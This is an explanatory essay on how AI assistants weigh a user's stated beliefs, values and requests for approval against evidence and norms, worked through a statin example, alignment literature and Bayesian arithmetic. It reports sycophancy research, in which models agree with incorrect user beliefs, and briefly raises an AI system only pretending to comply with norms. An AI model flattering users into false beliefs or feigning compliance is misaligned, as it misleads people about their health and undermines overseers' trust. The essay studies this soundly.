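# How AI systems should weigh user preferences against evidence and norms in their answers

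## What a user's message contains and what can justify an answer

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude use large language models to answer questions and carry out requests in ordinary language. People usually add other information to their questions, such as what they already believe, what they care about, how long the answer should be and, often, which answer they hope for. Whoever specifies, trains or tests an assistant has to decide which of these should change the reply. Most of the research is about sycophancy, which roughly means flattery and unwarranted agreement, but an assistant can also make the opposite mistake and override a choice that belongs to the user.

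Training is one source of the problem. Developers typically show people two answers to the same request, record which one each person prefers, and train the assistant to produce answers like the preferred ones. They often do this through a reward model, a second model that learns to predict those choices. A person may pick an answer because it is better informed or because it agrees with them, and the record doesn't show which. People do seem to prefer agreement, but only slightly. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, compared preferred answers with the rejected ones in three datasets. In the dataset with the largest gap, the preferred answer was more agreeable 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time, compared with 15.8% and 14.3% in the dataset with the smallest gap. The gap was often widest where agreement was appropriate.

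### One message, sorted

Suppose a user sends this:

> My ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke is 12%. My doctor wants me on a statin, but I hate taking daily pills. I'm convinced statins don't prevent anything. Answer in three sentences and tell me I'm right to refuse.

Doctors prescribe statins, which lower cholesterol, to prevent heart attacks and strokes. The message is short, but its parts should influence the answer in quite different ways.

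| Part of the message | Kind of content | What it may change |
|---|---|---|
| "My ten-year risk … is 12%"; "My doctor wants me on a statin" | Reported fact | The facts to reason from |
| "I hate daily pills" | Stated value | The choice between options |
| "I'm convinced statins prevent nothing" | Factual claim | Confidence in the claim, so far as the user's belief is evidence |
| "Answer in three sentences" | Format instruction | The form of the answer |
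| "Tell me I'm right to refuse" | Request for approval | Nothing of substance |

An assistant cannot check the 12%, so it has to reason from it. The number matters a good deal because current guidelines tie the decision to start a statin to scores from risk calculators such as SCORE2 and the American pooled cohort equations, as *Statin Therapy and Cardiovascular Prevention*, a review, reports. The user also reports the doctor's recommendation, which draws on training the user presumably lacks and probably on a medical history the message leaves out. That recommendation should make an assistant more confident that a statin would do this person some good, but whether the person should take one is a separate question. Meadows (2002), writing in the magazine of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes a division of labour in which the agency judges a drug's risks for a population,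 doctors judge them for the individual patient, and patients decide which risks to take in light of their own values.

Evidence can settle the user's claim that statins prevent nothing, and it contradicts the claim. WOSCOPS, a 1995 trial, compared pravastatin (a statin) with a placebo in men with high cholesterol. *The importance of LDL-C lowering in atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease prevention* reports that the men on the drug had 31% fewer non-fatal heart attacks and coronary deaths, with a 95% confidence interval of 17% to 43%. The absolute reduction was 2.4 percentage points, or about 24 fewer events for every 1,000 men. The user's claim is therefore wrong, although it is close to the truth to say that most people on a statin would have done just as well without it. The exact figures may not apply to this user, who may be a woman or have ordinary cholesterol, but many other trials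 in people at elevated risk also found a benefit.

The user gives no grounds for the conviction, so an assistant has very little reason to depart from the trial evidence. Models still do. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites tests on seven model families in which models agreed with incorrect beliefs 63.7% of the time on average (range 46.6% to 95.1%) after a plain statement of the form "I believe the answer is X". Those tests date from 2025, and newer models may do better.

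An assistant can learn from the closing request which answer would please the user, but nothing about statins, the user's health or what life on a daily pill would be like. The request might reasonably affect the tone of the answer, since the user may be uneasy about defying a doctor, but it should not affect the verdict. The verdict may still match what the user wants. Someone with a 12% risk could decide that the benefit is too small to be worth taking a pill every day, and how good that decision is depends on how the benefit compares with the burden. An assistant goes wrong if it reaches that verdict because the user asked for it, or if it leaves the user's false belief uncorrected. Three sentences are enough to correct the belief, give a rough size for the benefit and acknowledge that the choice is the user's, so the assistant has no reason to ignore the length limit.

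### The terms

A *preference* is a person's ranking of one option or answer above another, which the person may state or may show by choosing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats preferences as subjective comparative evaluations. They are evaluations rather than claims of fact, they belong to somebody, so "she prefers X to Y" differs from "X is better than Y", and they compare things. "I hate daily pills" is a *stated value*, something the user says matters to them, rather than a preference, because it ranks nothing above anything else. It can give a reason for a preference, in this case for going without a statin over taking one. The same user also has a preference about answers, for one that approves of going without the statin over one that does not. These two preferences are easy to confuse, and the choices that developers collect for training are between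 answers.

The statin message suggests one reason why an assistant should not define a user's preferences by their choices alone. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed that definition in 1938, but economists have mostly not adopted it. A user might refuse a statin because they hate pills or because they believe the pills don't work, and the refusal would look the same. Correcting the belief would remove only the second reason. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues more generally that people construct their preferences out of reasons and values, so a system that models only the preferences misses what produced them.

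A *belief* is something a person takes to be true, with more or less confidence. A user who writes "I'm convinced" is expressing strong confidence, which is a fact about the user and may or may not be evidence about statins. *Expertise* is enough knowledge and practised judgement in a field to make someone's conclusions there more reliable than an outsider's.

A *norm* is a standard of conduct accepted by a community or profession, or attached to a role. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives the example of etiquette, which calls for a handshake at a first meeting in Britain and a kiss on both cheeks in some other countries. Medicine has weightier norms, such as shared decision-making, in which doctor and patient choose a treatment together. People argue about norms and revise them, but one user's dislike of a norm doesn't change it.

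*Sycophancy* is giving a user's beliefs, wishes or self-image more influence on an answer than they warrant. Factual sycophancy concerns matters that evidence can settle, and social sycophancy is unwarranted approval of a user's conduct, character or moral position. Earlier definitions were narrower. According to *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), in 2022 Perez and colleagues described models as repeating back a user's preferred answers. Sharma and colleagues then introduced the popular definition of sycophancy as responses that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones. Cheng and colleagues added social sycophancy in 2025.

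Agreement alone is no sign of sycophancy, because users are often right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues count agreement as a fault only where the claim calls for correction, and they count strong disagreement with a valid claim as a separate fault. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose that a response is sycophantic when three conditions all hold: the user gives a cue, such as a belief or an invitation to agree; the response shifts towards the cue; and the shift damages the response's "epistemic integrity", meaning its factual grounding, its handling of uncertainty, its willingness to correct and similar qualities. An answer to the statin message that opens by telling the user they are right to refuse, and leaves out the trials, meets all three. An answer that corrects the belief and then grants that hating pills may be reason enough to refuse also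 shifts towards the user, but it stays accurate, so it is not sycophantic under this test. Li and colleagues add that a user may phrase the cue as a fact. An assistant should therefore check the claim whether or not the message includes "I'm convinced".

Most of the difficulty in applying the test comes from the condition about damage, because it requires some independent idea of what a sound answer would contain. Li and colleagues have tried the test on only 48 items, which shows that annotators can use it but not much more. It is similarly difficult to separate sycophancy from *personalisation*, the adapting of answers to one user. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) describes this boundary as unclear in the literature. One way to draw it is to ask what the user's wishes can justify. Shortening answers for someone who wants that is personalisation, while making the trial results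 sound better or worse to suit what someone already thinks of drugs is sycophancy.

### Explaining an answer and justifying it

If the assistant replies that the user is right to refuse, we can ask why it gave that answer and whether the answer was good. Philosophers similarly distinguish the reasons that explain or motivate an action from normative reasons, which count in its favour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates this with a finance minister who taxes sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a reason in favour of it and may also be the minister's own reason. A corrupt minister might introduce the same tax to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company, which would explain her action but not count in favour of it.

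An assistant's reply is explained by its training data, the rewards and the wording of the message. "The user asked for approval, and training had favoured agreeable answers" could be a complete and correct explanation of the reply, but it doesn't justify the reply because it has no bearing on whether refusing a statin is sensible. A justification would have to cite considerations such as the trial results, the 12% risk, the user's dislike of pills and the norm that competent adults decide on their own treatment. An assistant might also report the trials correctly only because training had rewarded a confident medical tone, and the trials would still justify the report. Someone who holds *preference absolutism*, the view that a user's stated preferences settle what counts as a good answer, would disagree and treat the request for approval as a justification in itself.

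If a tester deletes "tell me I'm right to refuse" from a user's message and the model's verdict flips, that request explains the original verdict. This strongly suggests sycophancy, but it doesn't show which verdict was right. To determine that, the tester has to look at the medical evidence and the user's values.

Lawyers have run into the same problem with automated credit scoring. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) argues that a loan applicant needs an argument based on the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual provisions, which the applicant and the supervisory authorities can follow, rather than an account of how a model turned its inputs into a score. According to the same article, the Berlin data protection authority was the first to require this kind of justification for automated decisions. The comparison with chat assistants is imperfect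 because statutes and contracts supply the premises in lending. In a conversation about statins, the premises have to come from evidence, professional norms and the user's own values, and people will disagree more about how to combine them.

Whether an answer is justified may also depend on what the assistant could have known. In an example of Judith Thomson's, a person comes home and flips a light switch, which by a freak coincidence badly burns a neighbour. Given all the facts, the person ought not to have flipped the switch, but given what they could have known, they did nothing wrong. Philosophers disagree about which of these judgements the word "ought" should express, and many use it for both. Similarly, if the user reports a risk of 12% but the real risk is 4%, an answer based on 12% is reasonable given what the user reported, but still wrong. The error matters to the user, which is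 a good reason to repeat the 12% in the answer, so that the user has a chance to notice the mistake.

### Parts that resist sorting

A user who says "I hate daily pills" is hard to dispute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003), perhaps the most widely accepted view is that people know their own mental states more securely than they know the outside world. A rival account traces their authority to social practice, so that anyone who replies "no, you don't" has misunderstood how such statements work. On both accounts, an assistant should take the user's word. But few if any philosophers now think people are infallible about all their mental states, and people are notably poor at identifying what caused them. In a study Nisbett and Wilson reported in 1977, people chose among identical products, apparently because of their position on the display, but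 explained their preference by the product's quality. Wilson later restricted the conclusion to causes outside people's awareness. If the user says "I hate them because they make me ill", that adds a causal claim to the feeling, and "I would never get used to it" adds a forecast. The user is better placed than the assistant to judge both, but evidence can count against them in a way that it cannot count against the hatred.

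Suppose the user had written that statins are not safe. "Safe" is close to what philosophers call a thick term, one that both evaluates and describes; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* uses "selfish" as an example. Meadows explains that the FDA considers a drug safe when its benefits outweigh its risks for the intended population and use, and quotes an official: "Safe does not mean harmless". Her account of the antihistamine Seldane shows how much judgement this takes. The FDA knew that Seldane could cause fatal heart rhythms in combination with certain other medicines, but kept it available because removing it would have left only one antihistamine that did not make people drowsy. Allegra came on the market in 1997 with the same benefits and without the danger, which made Seldane's known risks, though unchanged, much harder to accept and weighed heavily in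 the decision to withdraw it.

William Lowrance, in an influential definition cited in *Risk and Safety*, called a thing safe if people judge its risks acceptable. Martin and Schinzinger added that the judgement must rest on adequate knowledge. With that addition, an assistant can divide the user's claim into how often statins damage muscle, which is a question for evidence, and how much of that risk is worth taking, which is largely for the user to decide once they know the rates. Langdon Winner objected that definitions like Lowrance's replace the aim of removing hazards with endless weighing. His objection is strongest for workplaces, where one party may accept a risk on another's behalf, and weaker for a patient who would both bear the risk and get the benefit.

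A user can also phrase a moral claim as a fact: "It's a fact that doctors have no business medicating healthy people." Philosophers dispute whether there are moral facts at all. J. L. Mackie argued that there are none, because a moral fact would have to be objective and also motivate anyone aware of it, and he found it wholly implausible that anything could do both. An assistant can give a useful answer without taking a side in this dispute. Part of the user's claim is empirical, since trials provide evidence on whether treatment helps people who have no symptoms. The rest is a judgement about how doctors should behave, and people support such judgements with reasons that others can examine.

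andreiski, in *AI working within norms, AI working on norms*, defends this last step with two arguments for free will. One asserts that the feeling of being the author of one's actions is undeniable. The other distinguishes freedom from causation, which nobody has, from freedom to act on one's own reasons without compulsion. Most readers, andreiski expects, will rate the latter argument higher even though both reach the same conclusion. That seems right, but it supports grading the reasoning rather than fixing the answer, since a reasonable person can often deny a premise, as andreiski concedes.

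Bhattacharjee and colleagues use labels that allow for such cases. Besides valid, partially valid, invalid and unsupported, their labels include "contested" for real disagreement among experts or in the evidence, "religious or value-based" for claims that empirical checking does not suit, and "unverifiable" for personal experience. They do not exempt all moral claims from correction, and some in their data are labelled "invalid". When responding to these invalid moral claims, voters at Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, still favoured the more validating answer by 23.4 percentage points, while annotators for another dataset, Community Alignment, favoured the less validating answer by 2.3 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suspect that the annotators' roles and instructions explain part of the difference.

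## Whether a user's preferences can settle what counts as a good answer

If an assistant simply tells the statin user that they are right to refuse, the user gets the answer they asked for, and under preference absolutism that is a good answer. "Preference absolutism" is a label for a position, not an established term. Developers who train assistants on people's choices between answers don't necessarily hold this position, since they may treat those choices only as convenient evidence of quality. It is still a useful starting point because it is easy to state how more moderate views differ from it.

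The strong form of the view holds that the user's preferences settle everything, including facts. An assistant should agree that statins prevent nothing if the user would rather read that, and accuracy matters only when the user wants it. This is more plausible than it sounds, because most people who ask about a drug do want accuracy, and some requests don't need it, such as a novelist's request for a speech by a doctor who thinks statins are a fraud. But a user's preferences can conflict. Someone who wants to refuse statins would like an answer that approves of refusing, and presumably would also like to avoid a heart attack caused by a misunderstanding. The strong form gives no way to choose between these preferences. A defender could reply that the preference in the message wins because the user stated it, but that relies on a principle about which preferences count, and the user didn't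 supply that principle.

In the weaker form, the user's preferences settle everything except facts. The assistant reports the trials accurately, and the user decides which considerations matter, how much each one weighs and whether the assistant should express approval of refusing. This is harder to apply when a preference rests on a mistake. The user wants approval for a refusal that depends partly on the belief that statins don't work, and might no longer want to refuse once the assistant has corrected that belief. If the assistant approves anyway, it endorses a decision the user may be about to drop. If it waits to see what the user wants after the correction, it is deferring to a better-informed preference instead of the stated one.

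### The case for wide deference

Competent adults generally get to run their own lives, even badly, and the statin user will have to take the pills or live with the higher risk. The user also knows things an assistant can't work out from a few sentences, such as how much a daily pill would bother them and how they feel about risk in general. Julia Li's *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (2026) describes a tradition in economics that goes further and uses how well people's preferences are satisfied as a proxy for their welfare, on the grounds that people are better off the more they get what they prefer.

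People disagree about morality, often reasonably, and nobody has found a way to settle most of these disagreements. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) warns of a situation in which "some people simply impose their views on others". Deferring to each user looks like a way to avoid this.

The people who build an assistant are the best placed to impose their views through it. A doctor's odd opinions affect one practice, but a company's opinions about how to live could shape answers to millions of people. OpenAI gives a related reason for not judging instructions by its own view of the social good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the preferentist approach but share the worry. They think that if one developer built a single powerful system to satisfy all of humanity's preferences, the more likely result would be a "tyranny of creator values".

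These are good arguments, but they support deference about some things much more than others. Autonomy is a reason to let the user decide whether to take the statin, but not to leave out the trial results, because someone with false information has less control over the decision. Users know how much of a burden taking pills is for them, but this self-knowledge doesn't extend to what the pills do. Moral disagreement is a reason not to build one contested morality into an assistant, but if a user wants approval for reading a partner's private messages, deferring to the user means taking sides against the partner.

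Deferring to users' preferences also does not take much power away from companies, since they choose which preferences to measure and how. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies have learned to exploit people under the guise of serving their preferences. In its example, a user wants meaningful connection, the platform records this as "engagement", and the user ends up scrolling compulsively.

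### From preferences to the reasons behind them

The preferentist approach, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues define it, is a cluster of four ideas:

- People act roughly so as to satisfy their preferences, which a mathematical function can represent.
- Rational agents maximise expected utility (the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over the outcomes), and developers should design and analyse AI systems by that standard.
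- A system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences.
- A system that serves many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

Most approaches to aligning AI assume at least two of these. A preferentist doesn't have to be a preference absolutist, and could aim, for example, for what the user would prefer with better information. But most criticisms of preferentism also apply to absolutism, usually more strongly.

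The criticism starts from the claim, mentioned earlier, that people construct their preferences out of reasons and values. A model of choice that is common in machine learning, called Boltzmann rationality, illustrates why this matters:

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

Some models of choice assume that people are more likely to choose an option the higher its expected utility. A parameter, β, sets how reliably they pick the better option, from zero (at random) to infinity (always). Developers use these models in reverse, to infer utilities from choices. Suppose a user refuses a statin that they believe would lower their chance of a heart attack by p. If taking daily pills is a burden of size B and a heart attack would be a loss of size V, refusing has the higher expected utility whenever B is greater than p × V. That could be because the user finds daily pills very burdensome (B is large) or because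 they believe the statin would barely help (p is close to zero), so a system that learns only from the refusal can't predict whether the trial evidence would change their mind.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling decisions in three stages instead. People evaluate the options by several separate standards, weigh the results against each other ("commensurate" them), and then decide. The statin user might judge each option by its effect on health and by how much it intrudes on daily life. An assistant can correct the user's mistaken judgement about health without changing the weight the user gives to a life without pills. A preferentist could reply that developers only need richer data, such as people's explanations of their choices. That would help, but developers would then be relying mostly on the explanations rather than on the choices.

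The argument then holds that weighing sometimes fails because some values have no common scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between a democratic country where one risks severe poverty and a country that offers material security but no political freedom. Someone might prefer neither without thinking them equally good. If the two were exactly equal, a small grant for moving to the democracy should settle the choice, but for many people it wouldn't. A utility function can't represent this because it gives every option a number, so one option must rank higher or the two must tie. Li cites some experimental evidence for such gaps in people's preferences. In two decision-making experiments by Cettolin and Riedl, about half the participants chose in ways that standard models of rational preference do not allow.

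Defenders of expected utility reply that people with such gaps are open to exploitation. Someone might swap the democracy with the grant for the rich autocracy, since they don't prefer either, and then swap the autocracy for the democracy without the grant, which is worse than what they started with. But as Thornley and Petersen have pointed out, people can avoid this by never accepting an option that is worse than one they have already turned down. So a person can have gaps in their preferences without being irrational, and an assistant need not close them. If the statin user is torn between lower risk and a life without pills, there may be no preference for the assistant to satisfy. An assistant that always looks for the best option would then push the user towards an answer that doesn't follow from their own values.

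Expected utility theory also doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable. It requires preferences to be consistent and connects them to actions, but a person who wants revenge can be as consistent as one who wants to avoid pills. Most decision theorists would accept this and add that the theory was never meant to replace ethics. The point is therefore mainly an objection to the view that an assistant only has to satisfy the user's preferences.

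### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that developers should align a system with norms suited to its role. They do not reject learning from preferences altogether. For narrow tasks such as buying groceries, planning a trip or solving maths homework, people usually know how to trade cost against quality or time against comfort, and a single score can capture that well enough. For a general-purpose assistant, they propose the ideal of a good assistant, who

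- does not presume to be certain about what the person wants;
- recognises that some choices are hard, and helps the person choose with good information instead of pretending to know which option is best;
- understands the person's values, which can take priority over an immediate request;
- respects other people, and so may refuse to help harm them.

They also argue that developers already do something like this without describing it that way. Companies usually ask annotators which of two answers is more helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than which one they would like to receive, so the annotators' choices are evidence about a norm. This seems a fair account of trained annotators with written instructions. It fits Chatbot Arena less well, because voters there judge answers to their own questions by whatever standard they like.

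One alternative is to combine everyone's preferences, and it has a theorem behind it. The economist John Harsanyi showed that if every person and the system itself satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and if the system prefers whatever everyone prefers, then the system's utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities:

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

Harsanyi argued separately that the weights should be equal. The theorem needs complete preferences, and people may not have them. A sum of users' preferences may also measure what they would enjoy rather than what the system should do. In an example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, most users say they would enjoy a model that generates copyrighted stories, but copyright holders might reasonably claim a veto. Similarly, if most users preferred approval to correction, adding up their preferences would favour telling the statin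 user they are right.

In Li's health care example, pooling preference data from nurses and doctors would blur the difference between their jobs. Nurses may learn to focus on holistic care and speaking up for patients, and doctors on accurate diagnosis and treatment, while both professions accept principles such as respecting autonomy and avoiding harm.

The second part of the proposal is that the people affected should negotiate and agree on the norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this broadly contractualist, after the philosophical tradition that justifies rules by agreement. People who would never agree on how to rank all possible outcomes may still agree on rules, as drivers with different destinations agree on which side of the road to use. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour the more demanding versions of contractualism, in which each person must not only gain something but also have a justification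 they could not reasonably reject.

When Zhi-Xuan discussed an early version of this proposal online, one reader argued that norms alone give an assistant little guidance. An assistant that applied them literally could follow their wording while defeating their purpose. Avoiding this would require an understanding of human values, so developers would still have to solve the problem they started with. Zhi-Xuan agreed that literal compliance is not enough, and suggested that a system could consider several readings of a norm and infer the terms that people leave unstated. Zhi-Xuan expected this to be more tractable than learning everyone's preferences. The reply seems right in the statin case, since it takes little insight to see that "respect the patient's choice" doesn't mean "hide the trials".

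The same reader doubted that norms made for humans would work for AI, any more than they would in a society of octopuses. Norms about lobbying, for example, may depend on nobody being far better at persuading than others are at resisting. Zhi-Xuan answered that in the near term AI would mostly help people with existing work, where existing norms or extensions of them apply, but conceded that a sudden shift to an automated economy would make the worry very relevant. The reply therefore becomes weaker as AI systems do more on their own. Another reader thought that a system might only pretend to comply. Zhi-Xuan treated that as a separate problem, since the proposal is about what developers should aim at rather than how to make a system adopt the aim.

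A deeper objection is that existing norms may be bad. Zhi-Xuan answered that the target is the rules people would agree to after deliberating and justifying them to each other. AI systems could point out inconsistencies and propose changes, while people make the decisions. The reader then asked how the deliberation would end. A majority vote could let 60% of people exploit the other 40%, and requiring unanimity might never produce a rule. Zhi-Xuan mentioned freedom of expression, equality among speakers and undeluded thinking as the right conditions, but real negotiations rarely meet all of them.

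### Gabriel's six targets

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), Gabriel considered six candidates for what an AI system should align with: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values.

Almost nobody in the field wants systems to follow instructions completely literally, so following intentions is an obvious improvement. But a person can have a clear intention and still be mistaken, like the statin user, and in unforeseen situations there may be no intention to follow. Revealed preferences, which people show through their behaviour, also have problems. *Position* (2024), a paper on how humans and AI should adapt to each other, lists three: people have preferences for things that harm them, preferences about how other people behave, and preferences that adapt to their circumstances. Someone who has never been able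 to afford a treatment may have stopped wanting it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not sufficient.

Informed preferences, meaning what a person would want if they were rational and knew the facts, look much better. They fit the weaker form of absolutism if its defender lets the user reconsider. But it is hard to say what counts as informed. Should the statin user just know the trial results, or also have tried the pills for a month, or have watched a relative recover from a stroke? As Edelman and colleagues point out, a theory of preferences cannot answer such questions by itself, so anyone who filters preferences needs a standard from outside the theory.

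Interests are what is actually good for a person, regardless of what they want. Gabriel favours aligning AI with values, by which he means that the system does what it morally ought to do, as defined by the individual or by society. This leaves open which values to use and who selects them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mostly agree with his direction but think the target is too abstract to put into practice, so they narrow it to the norms of a role.

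### Thick models of value

Edelman and colleagues think that writing values down in ordinary language, as companies do in their published rules for models, is not enough either. In their example, a student asks an assistant instructed to be helpful for the answers to a take-home exam. The assistant could supply the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the concepts without solving the questions. All three are ways of being helpful, so the instruction doesn't determine which to choose.

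They propose "thick models of value", structured descriptions of what people care about and why, named after the thick concepts introduced earlier, such as "selfish". Such a model restricts what can count as a value without deciding which values people should have, much as a grammar restricts sentences but not what people say with them. For example, a model might count only things that are part of living well, not means to it, which would exclude acquiring wealth. It might require that a real community accept a norm, or that a new value correct an error or omission in an older one.

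The most developed example is moral graph elicitation, a method by Klingefjord and colleagues. A language model asked people what they would pay attention to when choosing a response in difficult cases, including how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some people who began with "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" ended up saying they would look for chances for the girl to consult trusted mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged whether a person would become wiser by following one value rather than another in that situation, and the method combined these judgements into a graph to identify the values participants collectively judged wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win.

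That figure is impressive for a question about abortion, but it measures acceptance and does not show that the resulting answers are better. A language model conducted the interviews and may have nudged people towards moderate-sounding values. Edelman and colleagues themselves describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations.

Edelman and colleagues suggest that when someone says they want "healthy living", an assistant could find out whether the person means vitality and joy in physical activity or better numbers on medical tests. An assistant could do the same for the statin user, who may hate pills because they feel like an admission of age or because they are one more thing to remember. A weekly pill box would help only with the second problem. But the approach also carries a risk, because Edelman and colleagues want to separate values from tastes, and hating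 pills looks a lot like a taste. An assistant that gave tastes little weight could dismiss the user's main reason for refusing. Edelman and colleagues do not propose ignoring tastes, but a thick model would need to leave room for them, because a taste can be a good reason for a decision about one's own life.

### The statin message under each standard

| Standard | Corrects the claim that statins prevent nothing? | Tells the user they are right to refuse? |
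|---|---|---|
| Strong preference absolutism | No | Yes |
| Weaker preference absolutism | Yes | Yes, because the user wants to hear it |
| Instructions | Not unless asked | Yes |
| Expressed intentions | If the user wants help deciding | Only if the user wants reassurance |
| Revealed preferences | Depends on which past choices count | Probably, if the user usually picks agreeable answers |
| Informed preferences | Yes | Only if the user would still refuse knowing the facts |
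| Interests | Yes, if that helps the user | Only if refusing is better for the user |
| Values, in Gabriel's sense | Yes, on most moral views | Depends on whose moral standard applies |
| Norms of a good assistant | Yes | No; explains when refusing is reasonable and leaves the choice to the user |
| Thick models of value | Yes | Asks first why the user hates pills |

Most of these standards require the assistant to correct the belief. The exceptions are strong absolutism and literal instructions, and very few people would defend either as a general rule for assistants. The standards differ more over what the assistant should do after that.

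Suppose the user accepts the trial results but still hates the idea of a daily pill. If informed preferences settle the answer, refusing is right for this user. If interests settle it, refusing may be wrong, because the benefit to the user's well-being from a modest reduction in the risk of a heart attack could outweigh the annoyance, and the assistant might recommend the drug anyway. Whether it should press the point is a question about paternalism. A good assistant, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe one, would say that people with the same risk reasonably choose differently, and would not say which choice is better. An assistant following weaker absolutism would give the user the approval they asked for. In many conversations the two replies would differ by only a sentence, but that sentence matters if the user treats the approval as a second opinion, because they would mistake a repetition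 of their request for a judgement on the merits of refusing.

### Who sets the norms

Role norms can guide an assistant only if somebody decides what they are. Doctors and nurses have had a long time to work out theirs, but general-purpose assistants are new, and so far the ideal of a good assistant is largely what developers and their annotators think it is. A critic can therefore object that role norms bring back the problem that made deference to users attractive, because a company still decides how to treat everyone and calls its decision a norm.

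Developers could borrow norms from the professions. Medicine's norm that doctors and patients make decisions together fits the statin message well. But an assistant can't examine the user, usually hasn't seen their records and doesn't answer to a licensing board, so norms that give doctors the authority to recommend a treatment may not apply to it.

*Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* (2026) proposes using the law as another source of standards, both as a "coach" that supplies models of good conduct and as an umpire that penalises bad conduct. Statutes and court decisions can coach because they already contain tested solutions to similar problems between people. In a democracy, legislation also has a better claim to legitimacy than a company's policy. But laws differ between countries, and an AI system could presumably flatter someone about their medical decisions in many ways without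 breaking any law.

Developers could also ask the people affected. Li cites a study by Bergman and colleagues in which historically disadvantaged groups in the United States discussed rules that differed from the developers' rules. This suggests that asking changes the result. Asking also takes participants' time and effort, and Li warns that the quality of the norms could depend on which communities have the means to organise such discussions, which could worsen existing inequalities.

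Actual agreement among everyone is out of reach. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest falling back on what people would agree to. Levine, Franklin and colleagues develop this idea in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, proposing that AI systems approximate agreement with methods that take less effort, chosen case by case. That may be the most practical option, but it weakens the claim to legitimacy. Someone has to decide which shortcuts are good enough, and a person who never took part can fairly ask why a prediction of their consent should bind them.

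A developer that builds an assistant to defer to its users on everything, as preference absolutism requires, has also chosen a norm on behalf of everyone, and the people affected by its users' decisions never agreed to it. In *A Matter of Principle*, Gabriel and Keeling make a similar complaint about two more popular standards, following human intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless". They argue that both standards are incomplete and are usually given the wrong kind of justification.

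The objection matters more when the norm is more contested. Hardly anyone would object to a norm that assistants report trial results accurately, whoever wrote it. Reasonable people disagree much more about how firmly an assistant should encourage a reluctant patient, so a company has less standing to decide that for everyone. It would make sense to hold every assistant to the norms that nearly everyone accepts and leave the rest to the user, at least where the user bears most of the consequences.

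Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer some support for this division. They say that disagreement does little harm where a system has little effect on other people, because each party can run a system that follows its own goals. But the same reasoning would seem to let the statin user run an assistant that always agrees with them about statins, since the risk falls mainly on the user. Agreement among the people affected does not obviously rule out such an assistant, though the ideal of a good assistant does, because that ideal includes helping people make informed choices. Supporters of the ideal still have to explain why a user who knowingly wants a different kind of assistant should not have one.

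## How much weight to give a user's stated belief

Most of the standards in the previous section require an assistant to correct a user's false belief, but sometimes the user is right and the assistant is wrong. When a user disagrees, the assistant therefore has to decide how much to revise its view. It can start by treating the user's statement as testimony, a form of evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more often people say something when it is true than when it is false.

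### Bayes' rule and a worked example

Bayes' rule turns this into a calculation. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

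Suppose an assistant is 95% sure of an answer and the user replies "I don't think that's right", without giving a reason. Suppose also that users object to 50% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. The claim to assess is that the answer is wrong, so the likelihood ratio is 0.5 / 0.1 = 5, and the odds of an error become

(0.05 / 0.95) × 5 = 5/19 ≈ 0.26

which is a probability of about 21%. Counting cases gives the same result. Out of 1,000 such answers, 950 are right and 50 are wrong. Users object to 95 of the right ones and 25 of the wrong ones, so 25 of the 120 objections are correct. The chance of an error has risen fourfold, which is a good reason to recheck the answer. It is not a reason to reverse it, since the answer is still right about four times in five.

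Repeating the objection adds very little evidence. Someone who has objected once will probably object again whether or not they are right, so the repetition has a likelihood ratio close to 1. An assistant that mistook it for fresh evidence would multiply the odds of error by 5 again, arrive at a 57% chance of error and drop a good answer. Repetition is slightly stronger evidence if the assistant has explained its reasoning in between, because the explanation will have persuaded some of the users who were wrong.

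Now suppose the user instead supplies a document, such as an official dosing table, that is 100 times more likely to read as it does if the assistant's answer is wrong than if it is right. The odds of an error become 100/19, or a chance of about 84%, so the assistant should change its answer. This calculation replaces the ratio for the objection with the ratio for the document. The user may have objected because of the document, in which case multiplying the two ratios would count the same evidence twice.

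| Assistant's confidence before | Chance of error after a bare objection (ratio 5) | Chance of error after the document (ratio 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77% | 99% |
| 80% | 56% | 96% |
| 95% | 21% | 84% |
| 99% | 5% | 50% |

The assistant's starting confidence matters as much as its opinion of the user. If it claims to be 95% sure but gets only 80% of such questions right, the 80% row applies, and after an objection with no reasons given, its answer is more likely wrong than right. Even if the assistant is wrong, the user's alternative may be wrong too, unless the question has only two possible answers.

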